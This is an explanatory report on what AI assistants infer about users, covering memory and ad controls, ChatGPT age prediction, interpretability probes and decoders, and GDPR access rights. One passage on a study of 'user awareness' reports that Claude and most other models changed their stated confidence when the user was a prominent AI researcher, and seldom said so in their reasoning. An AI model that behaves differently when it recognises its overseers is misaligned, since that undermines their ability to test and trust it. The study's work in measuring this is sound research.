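The result is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose that Ruth asks how to save money on a holiday, and her question has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), though real embeddings contain far more numbers. Her old letter to the debt collector has (0.8, 0.6), and a cake recipe she once asked for has (−0.6, 0.8). All three lists have a length of 1, so the dot product is the similarity. The software fetches the letter because its similarity to the question is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while the recipe's is only −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28.

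There is no stored statement that Ruth is poor, but the old letter still reaches the model when it could affect the answer. Seeing the stored numbers would not help her much, because the individual values seldom have a meaning a person could read. She would learn more from the list of passages the software fetched, which Claude's links and ChatGPT's Sources partly provide.

Companies can also compute an embedding for a person from everything that person has clicked on or written, then rank ads or videos by how close they are to it. Such a system could place Ruth's embedding near those of many people who book cheap hotels without assigning her to a category called "low income". OpenAI mentions "select signals" from a user's wider activity when it explains how it chooses ads, but it doesn't say what form they take, so users cannot tell whether they include embeddings. None of the settings pages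 described here lets users view or correct an embedding.

### Age prediction

OpenAI's age estimate is a segment label with immediate practical effects. The company began rolling out age prediction on 20 January 2026 and planned to extend it to the EU within weeks (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). A model estimates whether each account probably belongs to someone under 18. It uses how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user discusses.

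OpenAI's age prediction can override the date of birth that a user gave when opening the account, and it can change later. Suppose Ruth opens a new account and mostly uses it in the evenings to help her son with his homework. Her topics and hours might look like a schoolchild's. If she were wrongly classified as a minor, she could not work out which of her habits had caused the mistake, because OpenAI does not publish how much weight each signal carries.

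If the system flags Ruth as possibly under 18, it moves her account to ChatGPT for Teens, which reduces certain content, including graphic violence, sexual or violent roleplay, and material that promotes unhealthy dieting. The account stays active and shows no ads. If she previously used the adult version, OpenAI emails her and prompts her to verify her age.

OpenAI shows users this label in the Age entry under Settings, which indicates whether ChatGPT treats the account as belonging to someone under 18 or someone 18 or over. The entry does not show how confident the model was, which signals led to the result, or any narrower age estimate the system may have made. The category can also come from a stated or verified age, so an adult who sees "18 or over" cannot tell from the entry alone whether the model inferred it.

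Users cannot edit the category directly, but an adult whose account has been moved into the teen version can verify their age through an outside company, Persona. It may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or, in Italy, both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only the information needed to choose the right version, such as a date of birth or an age prediction. Verification can replace one inference with another, because a selfie yields only an estimate of age. After verification, OpenAI stops running its own age prediction on the account.

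Not every user can verify their age. In its original announcement, OpenAI promised that people wrongly placed in the under-18 version would "always have a fast, simple way" to confirm their age. It still offers verification to adults when an updated prediction moves them out of the adult version, but otherwise availability varies by account. In autumn 2026, a fault in the mobile apps also showed the option to some users who could not use it. Anyone who wants to object to the prediction itself can email OpenAI's privacy team.

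The system can also mistake a child for an adult. When an account moves to the adult version, ChatGPT may display a message about the newly available features. According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, a user who is still under 18 can respond by selecting "I'm under 18" and going through the same verification. A teenager who prefers the adult version has little reason to do so, so users are more likely to report being mistaken for minors than for adults. Parents cannot verify a child's age for them.

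### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026 and has since extended them to other countries. The ads appear below answers on the Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a separate system chooses the ads, and they do not influence the answers. Advertisers receive only aggregate figures, such as total views and clicks, and never see a user's chats or memories.

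The simplest ads don't require a profile. If Ruth asks for a cheap hotel near a station, the ad system can match the conversation with an advertiser that has described its customers as people planning budget trips. It may also use her general location and language. If she has personalised ads turned on, the system can also use her past chats, her saved memories and the ads she has hidden or clicked on. She could then see an ad for a debt advice service under a question about hotels because of the letter she wrote three days earlier.

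OpenAI does not allow ads near sensitive topics, such as personal health, mental health and politics, so Ruth should see no ad under her sick-leave email. OpenAI's examples do not include debt. The rule limits where ads may appear, not what OpenAI may infer from the surrounding chat.

Free and Go users can manage ad personalisation on the Ads controls page. One switch turns personalisation off, and another stops the system from using past chats and memory. With personalisation off, users still see ads based on the current chat. A menu under each ad includes "About this ad", which explains why the ad appeared. Ruth could not get the same information just by asking ChatGPT, because the chat model has no access to the ads by default. She would have to share the ad with it first.

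The page also shows the ads a user has seen and a list of topics, which is the closest thing in ChatGPT to Google's Ad Settings. A picture in OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* shows that the list was called "Interests" at launch. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* quoted the list's explanation: "As you interact and give feedback on ads, your interests will be saved here." Search Engine Land also described the entries as preferences inferred from how people responded to ads. OpenAI now calls them "Topics" and describes them more broadly, as the topics it uses to make ads more relevant.

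As OpenAI first described it, the list covered only part of what could affect an ad. A separate switch controlled the use of past chats and memories, and OpenAI did not say that a trait drawn from them would appear among the interests. The current wording is broad enough to include such traits, but OpenAI still does not promise to list them. If Ruth's old letter led to an ad for debt advice while her list of topics stayed the same, the page would be opaque, as Ad Settings was in the rehab experiment.

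OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that OpenAI will ask users to opt in before personalised ads begin, but does not name the countries where this applies. Until then, the system chooses ads using the current topic, the user's general location and device type. A European who sees an ad for a cheap hotel may therefore have no advertising profile in ChatGPT to inspect.

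Age prediction can change both what ChatGPT will discuss and whether an account carries ads. OpenAI shows no ads to accounts that it identifies as belonging to people under 18. An adult on the Free plan who suddenly stops seeing ads might suspect that OpenAI has identified them as under 18, though an ad-free setting or a change in the test could have the same effect.

### Meta, Microsoft and Google

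Meta uses conversations with its assistant to choose ads on its other services. It announced the policy in October 2025, and the change took effect on 16 December. Hersey and Figueiredo (2025) reported in *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads* that Meta had confirmed users would not be able to opt out. The Independent's *Meta to target ads based on your conversations with its AI chatbot* noted that the policy covered voice and text chats and would affect ads on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

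Meta left out the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea when the policy began. Hersey and Figueiredo described those exceptions as initial, so Meta had not ruled out extending the policy later. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*, from Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, also found that the December update excluded all three. As a result, a conversation with Meta AI could lead to related ads on Instagram for a user in the United States but not for one in the EU.

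Under Facebook's revised policy, Meta collects the prompts people write, the responses they receive, the actions they request and the feedback they give, according to *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025). Instagram's revised policy also covers what other people tell the assistant about a user, including messages the user has sent them (Naidu, 2025, *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*). If Ruth wrote to her sister about the debt collector, and her sister pasted the message into Meta AI to ask for advice, Meta would have information about Ruth's finances from a chat she never took part in, and Ruth's own conversations with the assistant might not show this.

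Microsoft gives people more control. It uses Copilot conversations to personalise ads only if the user allows personalised ads and leaves Copilot's personalisation turned on, and these settings are on different pages. Microsoft excludes signed-in users under 18 from personalised ads whatever their settings. It also promises that Copilot will not personalise conversations on the basis of health or politics, but this promise appears in a passage about chats with the assistant and may not cover ads.

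Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to tell users clearly if that changes. For now, if Ruth asks Gemini for a cheap hotel, her request should not put her in a category in My Ad Center, though typing the same words into Google Search might.

### Which records users can see and change

The controls differ more by type of record than by company. In late 2026 they were as follows:

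| Record | Can users see it? | Can they edit it? | Can they delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT saved memories | Yes, item by item | On some accounts | Yes |
| ChatGPT memory drawn from past chats | Partly, in a high-level summary | By submitting corrections | Yes, but the original chats remain |
| Claude topic files | Yes, all of them according to Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini memory | In a summary, if eligible | Yes, in the summary | Yes, in the summary |
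| Copilot memory, personal account | In a summary that Copilot writes on request | By telling Copilot | Yes |
| Copilot saved memories, Microsoft 365 account | Yes, item by item | By telling Copilot | Yes |
| ChatGPT age category | Only the category | Only by verifying their age | No, but verification ends further predictions |
| ChatGPT advertising topics | Yes | Indirectly, by giving feedback on ads | Yes, along with ad history |
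| Embeddings | No | No | No separate control |

"Yes" in the last column means that a control exists. Copies of a deleted note can remain elsewhere. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a saved memory completely to also delete the chat it came from and any file or connected app that contains the same information.

Providers also use some information about users that these controls do not cover. If Ruth switches off ChatGPT's memory, OpenAI may still make limited use of context from her chats for safety and security in "rare, high-risk situations", even in temporary chats, which do not otherwise add to the memory. Anthropic reserves the right to keep content that its trust and safety systems have flagged. If Ruth wrote that she could not face the debt collector any more, a safety system might treat her later messages with more care. This could benefit her, but she could not switch it off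 in the memory settings, and OpenAI does not describe any page that would show her it had happened.

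## What a model infers about a user during a conversation

Suppose Ruth deletes all her saved memories, turns off ad personalisation and opens a new chat. She asks for a hotel near the station and mentions that she doesn't get paid until Friday. The assistant suggests three hostels. If it did so because it inferred from her message that she was short of money, it acted on a run-time belief.

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Each of the model's layers computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. A layer uses the previous layer's activations for that token and earlier ones, so the activations for the last word of Ruth's message can carry information from the whole chat. The model uses the final layer's activations to calculate how likely each possible next token is. If "Friday" makes "hostel" more likely, information about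 Ruth's budget has passed through the activations. The provider doesn't need to keep the activations afterwards, because the model can compute them again from the text.

### Reading a trait with a probe

Researchers look for such information with a *probe*, a small classifier that they train to read a property, such as the user's presumed age, from a model's activations. The simplest kind uses one formula:

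p = sigmoid(x · θ)

Here x is the list of activations at one point in the model, and θ (theta) is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results to get the dot product, z. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns z into p, a number between 0 and 1. This is the probe's estimate of the probability that, for example, the user has a low income.

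If a model had only three activations, with the values (1, −0.5, 2), and the probe's weights were (0.8, 0.4, 0.5), the total would be 0.8 − 0.2 + 1 = 1.6. The sigmoid of 1.6 is about 0.83, so the probe's estimate of the chance of a low income would be about 83%.

To find the weights θ, researchers collect many chats and label each one with the user's income. They adjust θ until p is close to 1 for low-income users and close to 0 for everyone else. For a trait with several categories, such as age bands, they can train one probe per category and choose the category whose probe gives the highest p.

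### TalkTuner

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows people what a chatbot has inferred about them while they talk to it. The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, a Meta model that anyone can download to inspect its activations. The researchers trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Few real conversations come with reliable labels for all four, so they used synthetic chats in which a language model played a user with known attributes. On such chats, the probes chose the right category 94% to 98% of the time.

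The researchers could also alter the activations to raise or lower the model's estimate of the user's socioeconomic status. In one example, the chatbot answered the same question about flights to Hawaii by offering direct flights when the estimate was high and only connecting flights when it was low. A user who received the second answer would have had no reason to suspect that a better one existed.

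Nineteen people then tried the dashboard. After six turns of conversation, its readings matched what participants reported about themselves 78% of the time on average. The readings were right less often for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%). Both figures are below 78%, probably because they include earlier turns, when the model had less text to infer from. With so few participants, the size of the gap is uncertain.

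*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found a similar imbalance without looking at activations. An open model, Llama-3.3-70B, guessed users' traits from the text of real chat logs that contained no names or other identifiers. Its F1 scores were 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender. F1 penalises both false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect score is 1. Yet the model classified half of the women as men and about half of the Pakistani users as American or British, and it correctly identified nobody over 45. A model can therefore score well overall and still be wrong about most users in a particular group.

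### A reading of the user or of the words

A high probe score does not prove that the model has inferred something about its user. Viegas (2024), one of the TalkTuner researchers, raised this problem in a talk, using the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The probe for socioeconomic status classifies the writer as wealthy. It may have detected an inference the model made about the writer, or only the word "Rolls-Royce", which any model must represent to process the sentence.

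Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, put this doubt to the test by predicting TalkTuner's attributes from the wording of the synthetic chats alone. The scores ran from 0.91 to 0.98, nearly as high as those of the probes. Garg proposes judging a probe by how far it improves on such a simple method:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score the simple method reaches, and the ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full input. Suppose the simple method, using wording alone, scores 0.94, the probe scores 0.96 and a perfect score is possible. The probe then closes 0.02 / 0.06, or a third, of the gap between the floor and the ceiling, which is a much weaker result than 96% suggests. By this standard, TalkTuner's published accuracies cannot establish that LLaMa2Chat had a model of its user. They cannot rule it out either, because LLaMa2Chat would also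 have built any such model from the wording.

Probes also find some signal in real conversations. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained probes on two collections of chats by people who had disclosed their demographics. In some later layers, the probes generally did better than both random guessing and always choosing the largest group. Neither comparison accounts for wording, so Garg's objection applies here too.

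### From a cue to a different answer

Even if the activations contain a trait, the model may not use it. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, looked for a direct link between a trait's presence in the activations and the model's use of it. They wrote pairs of conversations that covered the same topics and ended with the same request for five film recommendations. One conversation in each pair contained cues to the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or playground games, but never named the trait. The other contained neutral remarks.

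For each pair, the researchers subtracted the neutral activations from the cued ones, in the layers that mattered most for the recommendations, and measured the size of the difference:

signal = ‖A(cued) − A(neutral)‖ / ‖A(request alone)‖

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, treated as an arrow in space. Dividing by the length of the activations for the bare request puts different layers on the same scale.

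Cues that a user was Black or a child changed the film recommendations of all five open models, and a larger signal for these cues went with a larger change. The study's strongest correlation was 0.87, for cues that a user was Asian. Cues that a user was White did not significantly change any model's recommendations, and the signal for them had little relation to the films recommended. When Yan and colleagues removed the direction that a cue had added to the activations, the cue's influence on the answer often fell, which is better evidence than a probe score that the model was using the information.

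Turning this into a disclosure for a particular person would be hard. The researchers could measure the signal because every conversation had a neutral version. Ruth's chat about the hotel has none, so somebody would have to decide which of its words were signs of poverty and write a version without them. When a conversation contained two kinds of cue, the recommendations also changed by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the separate effects, so a disclosure that listed a separate strength for each trait would overstate their combined effect.

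### Transluce's decoder

A probe can detect only the trait it was trained for. The research lab Transluce built a tool called a decoder that takes questions in ordinary language, such as what nationality the model has inferred for the user (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*).

Choi and colleagues counted an answer as right if it matched the model's *revealed belief*, meaning the trait that the model's later answers assume. If a user asks where to renew a driving licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it has revealed a belief that the user lives in Japan. The user's real nationality would be a poor standard for what the model believes, because the model may be wrong about its user.

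The researchers then generated prompts that gave a model information about a user, followed by a question whose answer would depend on it. They kept up to 109,000 examples in which the model's answers agreed with that information. Finally, they trained a copy of the model to answer questions about the original's activations. The copy received activations only from the user's question, not from the passage containing the information, so it could not simply extract the answer from that passage.

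The team tested the decoder on PRISM, a collection of real conversations with people who had also filled in a survey. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder identified the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. It matched the model's revealed belief about gender 73% of the time, and predicted that belief better than a probe trained on people's actual gender. For Llama-3.1-70B, the decoder was right about gender 47% of the time, while asking directly gave the right answer 26% of the time with free-form questions and 6% with multiple choice. For traits other than gender, asking directly often worked about as well as the decoder, perhaps because models answer questions about them more readily.

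Revealed beliefs were hard to measure in real chats because the prompt itself can bias the answer. When the researchers asked the models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found only two prompts that avoided this bias, and these worked only for gender and only on the smaller model. For traits such as age and employment, they had to use the survey answers instead. Somebody using the decoder to read Ruth's presumed income would have no comparable way to check whether the reading was right.

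Another experiment provides evidence that the decoder reads something the model uses. Transluce used a method from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) to trace the model's inference that a user was French to 14 neurons, the individual units inside a layer. When the researchers turned these neurons up, the model became more likely to treat other users as French. The decoder's answers shifted in the same direction, although nobody had trained it on such changes. A month later, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) extended the approach in *Predictive Concept Decoders* by training assistants to predict a model's behaviour from its activations.

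### Belief Self-Distillation

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's own multiple-choice answers as the standard for what it infers about a user. The study covered three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 13 attributes, including gender, continent, education, income and emotional state. About half of the 58,000 training texts were real conversations, and the rest were adversarial prompts.

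The method has four steps:

1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, for instance whether the user's income is low, middle or high. The researchers vary the wording and the order of the options and average the probabilities the model gives to each answer. These averages are the "belief".
2. The model reads the same conversation without the questions. The researchers take its activations, h, at one layer and compress them from 4,096 numbers to 128 with a table of weights, A. The result is the user vector, v = Ah.
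3. A second copy of the model receives the questions but never sees the conversation. A second table of weights, B, converts the user vector back to full size, and the system adds the result to this copy's activations, which become h + Bv.
4. Training adjusts A and B until the second copy's answers match the first copy's as closely as possible. The model itself stays unchanged.

The second copy receives information about the user only through the 128 numbers, so training forces A to keep whatever the first copy needed for its answers. After training, researchers can read the vector with ordinary probes. Holmov and colleagues also tested an approach common in earlier research, training probes on synthetic prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages F1 over the categories so that small groups count as much as large ones. Each range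 covers the three models.

| What the probes learned from | Score on explicit cues | Score on natural chats |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, explicit cues | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Activations, the model's own beliefs | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |
| User vector, the model's own beliefs | 0.52–0.70 | 0.66–0.68 |

The fall from about 0.98 to about 0.4 is a reason for caution about every probe that has done well only on artificial chats, including TalkTuner's. Part of the fall comes from a change in scoring. On the natural chats, a reading counts as correct if it matches the model's multiple-choice answer, and only the other two sets of probes were trained on such answers. The table also shows that the compression itself did not improve the readings. Probes on the full activations, when trained on the right labels, did slightly better than probes on the user vector.

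The vector was more useful for changing the model's beliefs. To move a user from one category to another, Holmov and colleagues calculated the difference between the average vectors of the two groups and added it to the model's activations. On Llama-3.1-8B, this changed 78% of the model's answers about the user to the new category, compared with 21% when the researchers used the full activations and 13% for a random change of the same size. Adding the difference also disturbed answers about other attributes. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to Ruth's case, changing the user's inferred income from middle to low moves the travel recommendations towards cheaper options.

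The researchers also read the average of all the user vectors, which roughly indicates a model's default assumptions about a user when it has little information. All three models leaned towards a man from Europe with a middle income and no interest in politics, though with little confidence. This default probably reflects the conversations in the training set. It suggests that a model may still treat a user who reveals nothing as a particular kind of person.

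### What a reading can establish

TalkTuner's user study checked readings of the model against people's real traits, Transluce mostly checked them against the model's later behaviour, and Holmov and colleagues checked them against its answers to multiple-choice questions. These standards can give different results. If a probe indicates that the model has inferred that Ruth is poor, and she is not, the probe may have misread the model, or it may have correctly detected a mistaken inference. Her bank statements could show that the inference was wrong, but not whether the model had made it.

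The model's own answers aren't a secure standard either. Transluce found that Llama-3.1-70B's direct answers about gender were a poor guide, so Belief Self-Distillation may sometimes learn to reproduce a model's quiz answers rather than what influences its advice. Holmov and colleagues reduce this risk by using the probabilities of the answer options, so that the model cannot refuse or hedge, and by testing whether edits to the vector change its replies. They acknowledge that beliefs may still depend on how the model is asked.

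None of these methods can produce a full list of what a model has inferred. TalkTuner covered four attributes, Holmov and colleagues covered 13, and Transluce's training data covered 80. The 13 include income but not physical health, so a page based on those attributes could show Ruth that the model had inferred she was poor but omit its inference that she was ill. Transluce's decoder can answer questions about traits outside its training data, but only if someone thinks to ask about them.

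Readings also change quickly. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* tested the small model Llama-3.2-3B and found that its estimate of the user's age changed at once when the chat announced that a new person was typing, and within one or two turns when the user changed abruptly without an announcement. *What gives you away: how LLMs form opinions of you* used the same model, altered one feature of a message at a time, and found that a single emoji moved the estimate of gender more than any other edit. If Ruth's son took over her chat to ask about his homework, a reading taken five minutes later might describe him.

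### What a provider would have to build and run

Whether a provider could produce a model's inferences about a user on request is a separate question from whether the law counts them as personal data. A provider can access its own model's activations, which outsiders cannot do if the model is closed. It would then have to choose which traits to look for, collect conversations labelled for those traits, and train a probe or decoder. It would probably have to repeat some of this work for each new model, because a probe or decoder trained on one model's activations does not carry over directly to another's.

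The amount of computation depends on the method. A linear probe adds one dot product per trait, which is negligible compared with generating the reply. Transluce trained its decoder for the 8-billion-parameter model on a single H100, a processor designed for AI, and needed eight for the 70-billion-parameter one. After training, each question to a decoder requires another run of a language model.

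The provider would also have to choose when to take the reading. It could do so during the chat and save the result, but that would create a stored inference about Ruth's income where none existed. It could instead wait for her request and run the old conversation through the model again. For that it would need the chat, the same version of the model, and everything else in the input at the time, including any memories she had since deleted.

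### Closed models

Most of the evidence so far comes from open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Only a provider can look inside a closed assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic has published some results from looking inside Claude. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that puts Claude's activations into words.

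The tool uses two copies of the model. One receives the activations for a single token and writes a short description of them. The other tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and nobody has to specify in advance which traits to look for. On three Claude models, the descriptions included traits that the context implied, such as a user's gender or occupation.

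In one case the tool exposed a false inference about a user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In a conversation where it replied in Russian, the descriptions called the user a native Russian speaker before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They found the likely cause in faulty training data, which paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. The user would have received a confusing reply and found no saved memory that explained it.

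Anthropic used the tool to audit models before release, but it would be difficult to offer to users in its present form. The descriptions often contain false details. They are more reliable about broad themes, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs over several tokens, but a user who read the raw text could easily object to an inference that Claude had never made. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token in a 10,000-token chat would produce about five million tokens of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to do this for much longer chats.

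Outsiders who can't see a closed model's activations can still study how its answers vary with the user. In mid-2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues did this in *User awareness in frontier models*. They gave Claude 280 user identities, mainly through an email address and a short memory file, and set it tasks in which the identity should not have mattered. When the user was a well-known person in AI, Claude's reported confidence that it would act as it had predicted was lower by 1.4 percentage points on average. For Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, it was lower by 5 points. In a smaller comparison of 24 models from several companies, 22 expressed less confidence when the user was Askell than when the user was an ordinary person.

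These experiments supplied the user's name, so they tested what models do with an identity more than what they infer from a chat. The results are still relevant to any record a provider might keep of a model's reasoning. In the main experiments, the judge found that Claude's reasoning mentioned recognising the user in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%), though some of that reasoning was available only in summary. A user who obtained such a record would seldom have learned that her identity had affected the answer.

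## Which inferences a provider must disclose

A provider could read from its model's activations that Ruth seems poor and still have no legal duty to tell her. Under the GDPR, the duty depends on whether the inference is personal data and whether the provider is processing it when she asks. The answers have to come from the regulation's general wording and the judgments of the Court of Justice of the EU, which has the final say on what that wording means.

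### The wording of the GDPR

The general right of access in Article 15(1) and the right in Article 15(3) to a copy of the data "undergoing processing" both apply regardless of where the data came from. Recital 63, in the regulation's preamble, refers more narrowly to data "which have been collected" about a person. A provider could therefore argue that the right covers Ruth's messages, which it collects, but not its conclusions, which it produces itself. This argument is weak because a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it.

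The definition of profiling in Article 4(4) favours Ruth, because profiling a person produces evaluations or predictions about them. Article 4(4) does not classify these results as personal data, but "Ruth has money problems" plainly relates to her, as Article 4(1) requires of personal data.

Article 14 concerns personal data that a controller did not obtain from the person. The controller must tell people, without being asked, which categories of such data it processes, for what purposes and from what source. If Article 14 covers data that the controller generates itself, a provider that infers its users' incomes should at least say so in a privacy notice.

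Under Article 15(4), providing a copy must not adversely affect the rights and freedoms of others, including their trade secrets. This can restrict what a provider hands over, but it doesn't determine whether an inference is personal data.

### From *YS* to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

The Court's early case law was less favourable to Ruth. In *YS and Others* (2014), people who had applied for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal document in which an official had recorded their details and analysed their legal position. The Court, applying the directive that preceded the GDPR, held that the facts about the applicants were personal data but the legal analysis was not. In its view, the analysis was information about how the authority had applied the law. Applicants could not check it and have it corrected the way they could a wrong date of birth, and access to it would have served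 open government more than privacy. The authority also did not have to provide a copy of the document, since a full and intelligible summary of the data was enough.

A broad reading of *YS* would let a controller withhold much of what it concludes about people, because a conclusion is usually an analysis of facts. The Court took a different approach to opinions in *Nowak* (2017), where a trainee accountant wanted to see his script from an exam he had failed. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It read "any information" in the definition of personal data to include opinions and assessments, provided that they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect.

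The Court also contrasted Nowak's position with that of the applicants in *YS*. Seeing the script would not entitle him to correct his wrong answers afterwards, but it could protect his privacy, for instance by revealing that somebody had mixed up two candidates' papers. Ruth's situation is similar, because an assistant that has attributed the previous tenant's debts to her has made much the same kind of mistake.

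The test in *Nowak* also covers labels that nobody outside the company could understand. The inference "Ruth has money problems" relates to Ruth through its content. A code such as "segment 4417" has no obvious content, but it relates to her through its purpose if a provider attaches it to her account to choose her ads, and also through its effect if the ads change as a result.

In *CRIF* (2023), a man asked an Austrian credit information agency for copies of emails and database extracts containing his data, and the agency sent him a list instead. The Court held that a copy must be a faithful and intelligible reproduction of all the data. The controller must provide extracts or whole documents only if the person needs them to exercise his rights effectively. The Court also stated that personal data include information that results from processing, such as an assessment of creditworthiness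 or ability to pay. An assistant's conclusion that Ruth is short of money is close to such an assessment.

*Másdi* (2024) concerned Covid immunity certificates in Hungary. The Court held that the duty to inform people under Article 14 applies to all data a controller has not collected from them, including data the controller generates in its work. The applicant did not benefit much from this reading, because it also brought the authority's data within an exception to the duty. For a commercial AI provider without such an exception, the duty covers inferred traits.

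In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU applied *Másdi* to a commercial profile. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked the credit agency that made the assessment for information, its answer indicated that her credit standing was very good. The Austrian court handling her case saw clear signs that this information did not match the profile the agency had used.

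The Court explained in paragraph 63 of the judgment that the right to check the data behind a decision comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), not from the separate right to an explanation in Article 15(1)(h). It added in paragraph 64 that if the agency had failed to give her the profile it produced for the phone company, the remedy was access to that profile. It cited *Másdi* there for the principle that the GDPR's information duties extend to data a controller generates itself.

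Paragraph 64 is conditional because the Austrian court had to establish what the agency had withheld. *Másdi*, moreover, was about Article 14, and the Court did not explain how its reasoning extends to Article 15. But the Court had already said in *CRIF* that an assessment of creditworthiness is personal data, so the right of access almost certainly covers a stored profile. The Court also repeated that people need access in order to correct or erase their data or object to its use, and they cannot do so for a profile they have never seen.

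A provider could still rely on *YS* to withhold reasoning that is not about a particular user, such as a rule that people on a tight budget should see hostels first. It would have more trouble using *YS* to withhold the statement that Ruth is on a tight budget.

### The European regulators' guidelines

The EDPB reached a similar view in its Guidelines 01/2022 on the right of access. The final version, adopted in 2023, lists derived data and inferred data separately among the kinds of data that an access request can cover. A controller derives data when, for example, it works out a person's country of residence from their postcode. The examples of inferred data include credit scores, algorithmic results, the results of a health assessment and the results of a "personalization or recommendation process".

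The last example is close to what assistants do. If an assistant recommends three hostels to Ruth, the recommendations are the result of such a process, but she already has them in her chat and wants to know what led to them. The guidelines support her access to that information if the provider has stored it as a profile or a score. They don't say whether a result also includes every intermediate step in the computation.

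The guidelines do not bind courts, though national regulators helped write them and use them when handling complaints. They also state that an answer should reflect the data a controller has when the request arrives, so the controller need not supply data it no longer has. A controller that keeps data only briefly should make sure that people can still obtain them, and no controller may erase data to avoid answering a request.

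### Records that a provider keeps

A saved memory is the simplest case. If an assistant has saved the note "Ruth has money problems" about a user, she is entitled to see those words, whether she dictated them or the model wrote them unprompted.

The same rule covers a chat-history summary. Under *CRIF*, a copy must reproduce the data faithfully, so if a provider stores a fuller summary for the model than it shows on the settings page, it could not meet an access request by supplying only the shorter one.

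A segment label is also personal data, and so is any score stored with it. For example, if OpenAI keeps the probability behind a ChatGPT user's age category, that probability relates to the user as much as the category does.

Stored working notes could require closer reading because they may mix remarks about the user with general ones. A model might write, "She seems short of money. Budget travellers usually care about location, so start with the hostel near the station." The first sentence is an assessment of Ruth, as in *Nowak*. The remark about budget travellers is closer to the legal analysis in *YS*, although Ruth might need the whole passage to understand the part about her.

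Embeddings are harder to disclose because a copy must be both faithful and intelligible. An embedding of Ruth's activity relates to her if the provider uses it to decide what she sees, but a faithful copy would be a file of 1,500 numbers that is useless to her, and a sentence describing those numbers would no longer be a copy. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* confirms that the duty to communicate in a clear and intelligible form applies to all the data and information in Article 15. A provider could meet both requirements by supplying the numbers and explaining what it uses them for and which passages or activities they represent, though the Court has not said whether that would be enough.

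Some information about Ruth may be in another person's account, such as the message her sister pasted into Meta AI. If the provider can identify Ruth from it, it is her personal data. It may also be her sister's personal data, and a copy of the whole chat could reveal things her sister wanted to keep private. In such conflicts, the Court looks for a way to provide the data that respects both people's rights, which might mean giving Ruth only the sentences about her.

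A provider might also replace her name with a code before passing a label to an advertising partner. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU body had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte, with a code in place of each commenter's name. The Court held that such data are personal for a recipient only if that recipient has means it could reasonably use to identify the person. But the EU body could identify the commenters, and its duty to inform them depended on that, not on whether Deloitte could identify them.

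Ruth can therefore ask her provider for the label, but she might have no claim against a partner that received only a code and could not work out who she was. *EDPS v SRB* also confirmed that personal opinions relate to the person who holds them, because they express that person's thinking. A model's opinion of Ruth is still not the model's personal data, since only natural persons have personal data.

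### Inferences that nobody recorded

The law is less clear about an inference the assistant makes only at run time. Suppose the assistant suggests hostels to Ruth because of such an inference, and the provider keeps only the chat. One view is that she has a right to the inference because the provider processed it, however briefly. The other is that the provider has nothing to copy, and Article 15 does not require anyone to create a record.

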